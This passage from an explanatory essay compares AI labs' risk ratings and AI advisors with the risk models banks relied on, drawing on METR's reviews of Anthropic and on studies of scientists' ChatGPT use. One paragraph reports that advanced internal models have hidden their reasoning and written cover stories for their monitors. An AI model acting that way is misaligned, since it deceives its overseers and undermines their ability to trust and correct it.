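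AI companies also have a number needed for approval, but it differs from a bank's. A rating such as "critical" determines how OpenAI may run a model, and Anthropic's threshold affects what its safety policy requires. AI models supply part of the evidence, as Claude did when it searched the contractors' conversations. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often its agents succeed, though only on tasks where it could check the actual outcome. In the documents so far, people still choose and debate the rating.

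It is unknown whether anyone's pay depends on such a number. Employees who own shares gain if a release succeeds, which gives them a general reason to be optimistic. At the banks, bonuses based on first-day profit created a much more specific incentive. Anthropic's incentives may even conflict, since a company preparing to sell shares might want investors, but not regulators, to hear that its research is going twice as fast.

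The outside reviewers have been much less accommodating than the banks' auditors. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's previous risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." But Anthropic can publish without METR's consent, whereas a bank needed its auditor's. Anthropic also controls what METR may reveal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. According to METR's November assessment of the pace of research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Anthropic's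 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shareholders don't control, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but by August it had not asked for one.

Many outsiders use the same models. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model what to investigate. Those with a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the model to improve or evaluate it. If thousands of scientists get similar suggestions, fewer of them may find evidence against a popular view. But nobody cuts off scientists whose conclusions are too far from ChatGPT's, whereas Totem cut off trading desks with unusual prices.

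The most important difference so far is that a bank that used a better risk model than its competitors could lose money for years, while a company that asks a second AI model for advice, or ignores AI advice altogether, can still release its product and record its profits. This could change if insurers, regulators or auditors began to expect an AI model's approval before giving their own.

### An advisor that can object

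The Gaussian copula could only output a number, and a Value-at-Risk figure could not include a warning that house prices might fall. An AI advisor can explain its reasoning, list what would prove it wrong, and argue the other side on request. Claude raised objections that were probably inconvenient for its maker. In laboratory groups, junior members felt less isolated when an AI made counterarguments. AI advisors could therefore support dissent much better than the banks' models did.

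Someone still has to ask an AI advisor for criticism. Anthropic asked Claude what was missing from its draft, but an executive in a hurry can ask for the best case for a release and get only that, much as JPMorgan's staff favoured the reassuring risk figures in 2012. Because an AI advisor can produce a new opinion in seconds, people have even more opportunity to keep asking until they get one they like.

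The objections also have to be sincere. An AI advisor might try to mislead people, which a bank's risk model could not do, however wrong it was. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher thought that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully". If so, an AI advisor may be least reliable on whether AI models are dangerous, because it would be giving advice about itself.

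Today's dissent is also not guaranteed to stay open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to. A company that discloses by choice can stop when the disclosures become too damaging.

There is no documented case so far of an AI advisor silencing a warning in a company or government. In the nearest case on record, it was the AI, Claude, that objected to leaving out an incident, and people left it out anyway. This is only moderately reassuring, because firms have used AI advisors heavily for only a short time, and most of what is known about silenced bankers came out after their firms had failed and investigators had read the emails.

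Such a case might be easier to prove than it was at the banks, because conversations with an AI model usually leave a record. In March 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the questions the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT. Similar records could show a manager describing a colleague's concern to a model, getting a reason to dismiss it, and repeating that reason in a meeting. But companies hold most of these records and have little reason to search them for such cases.
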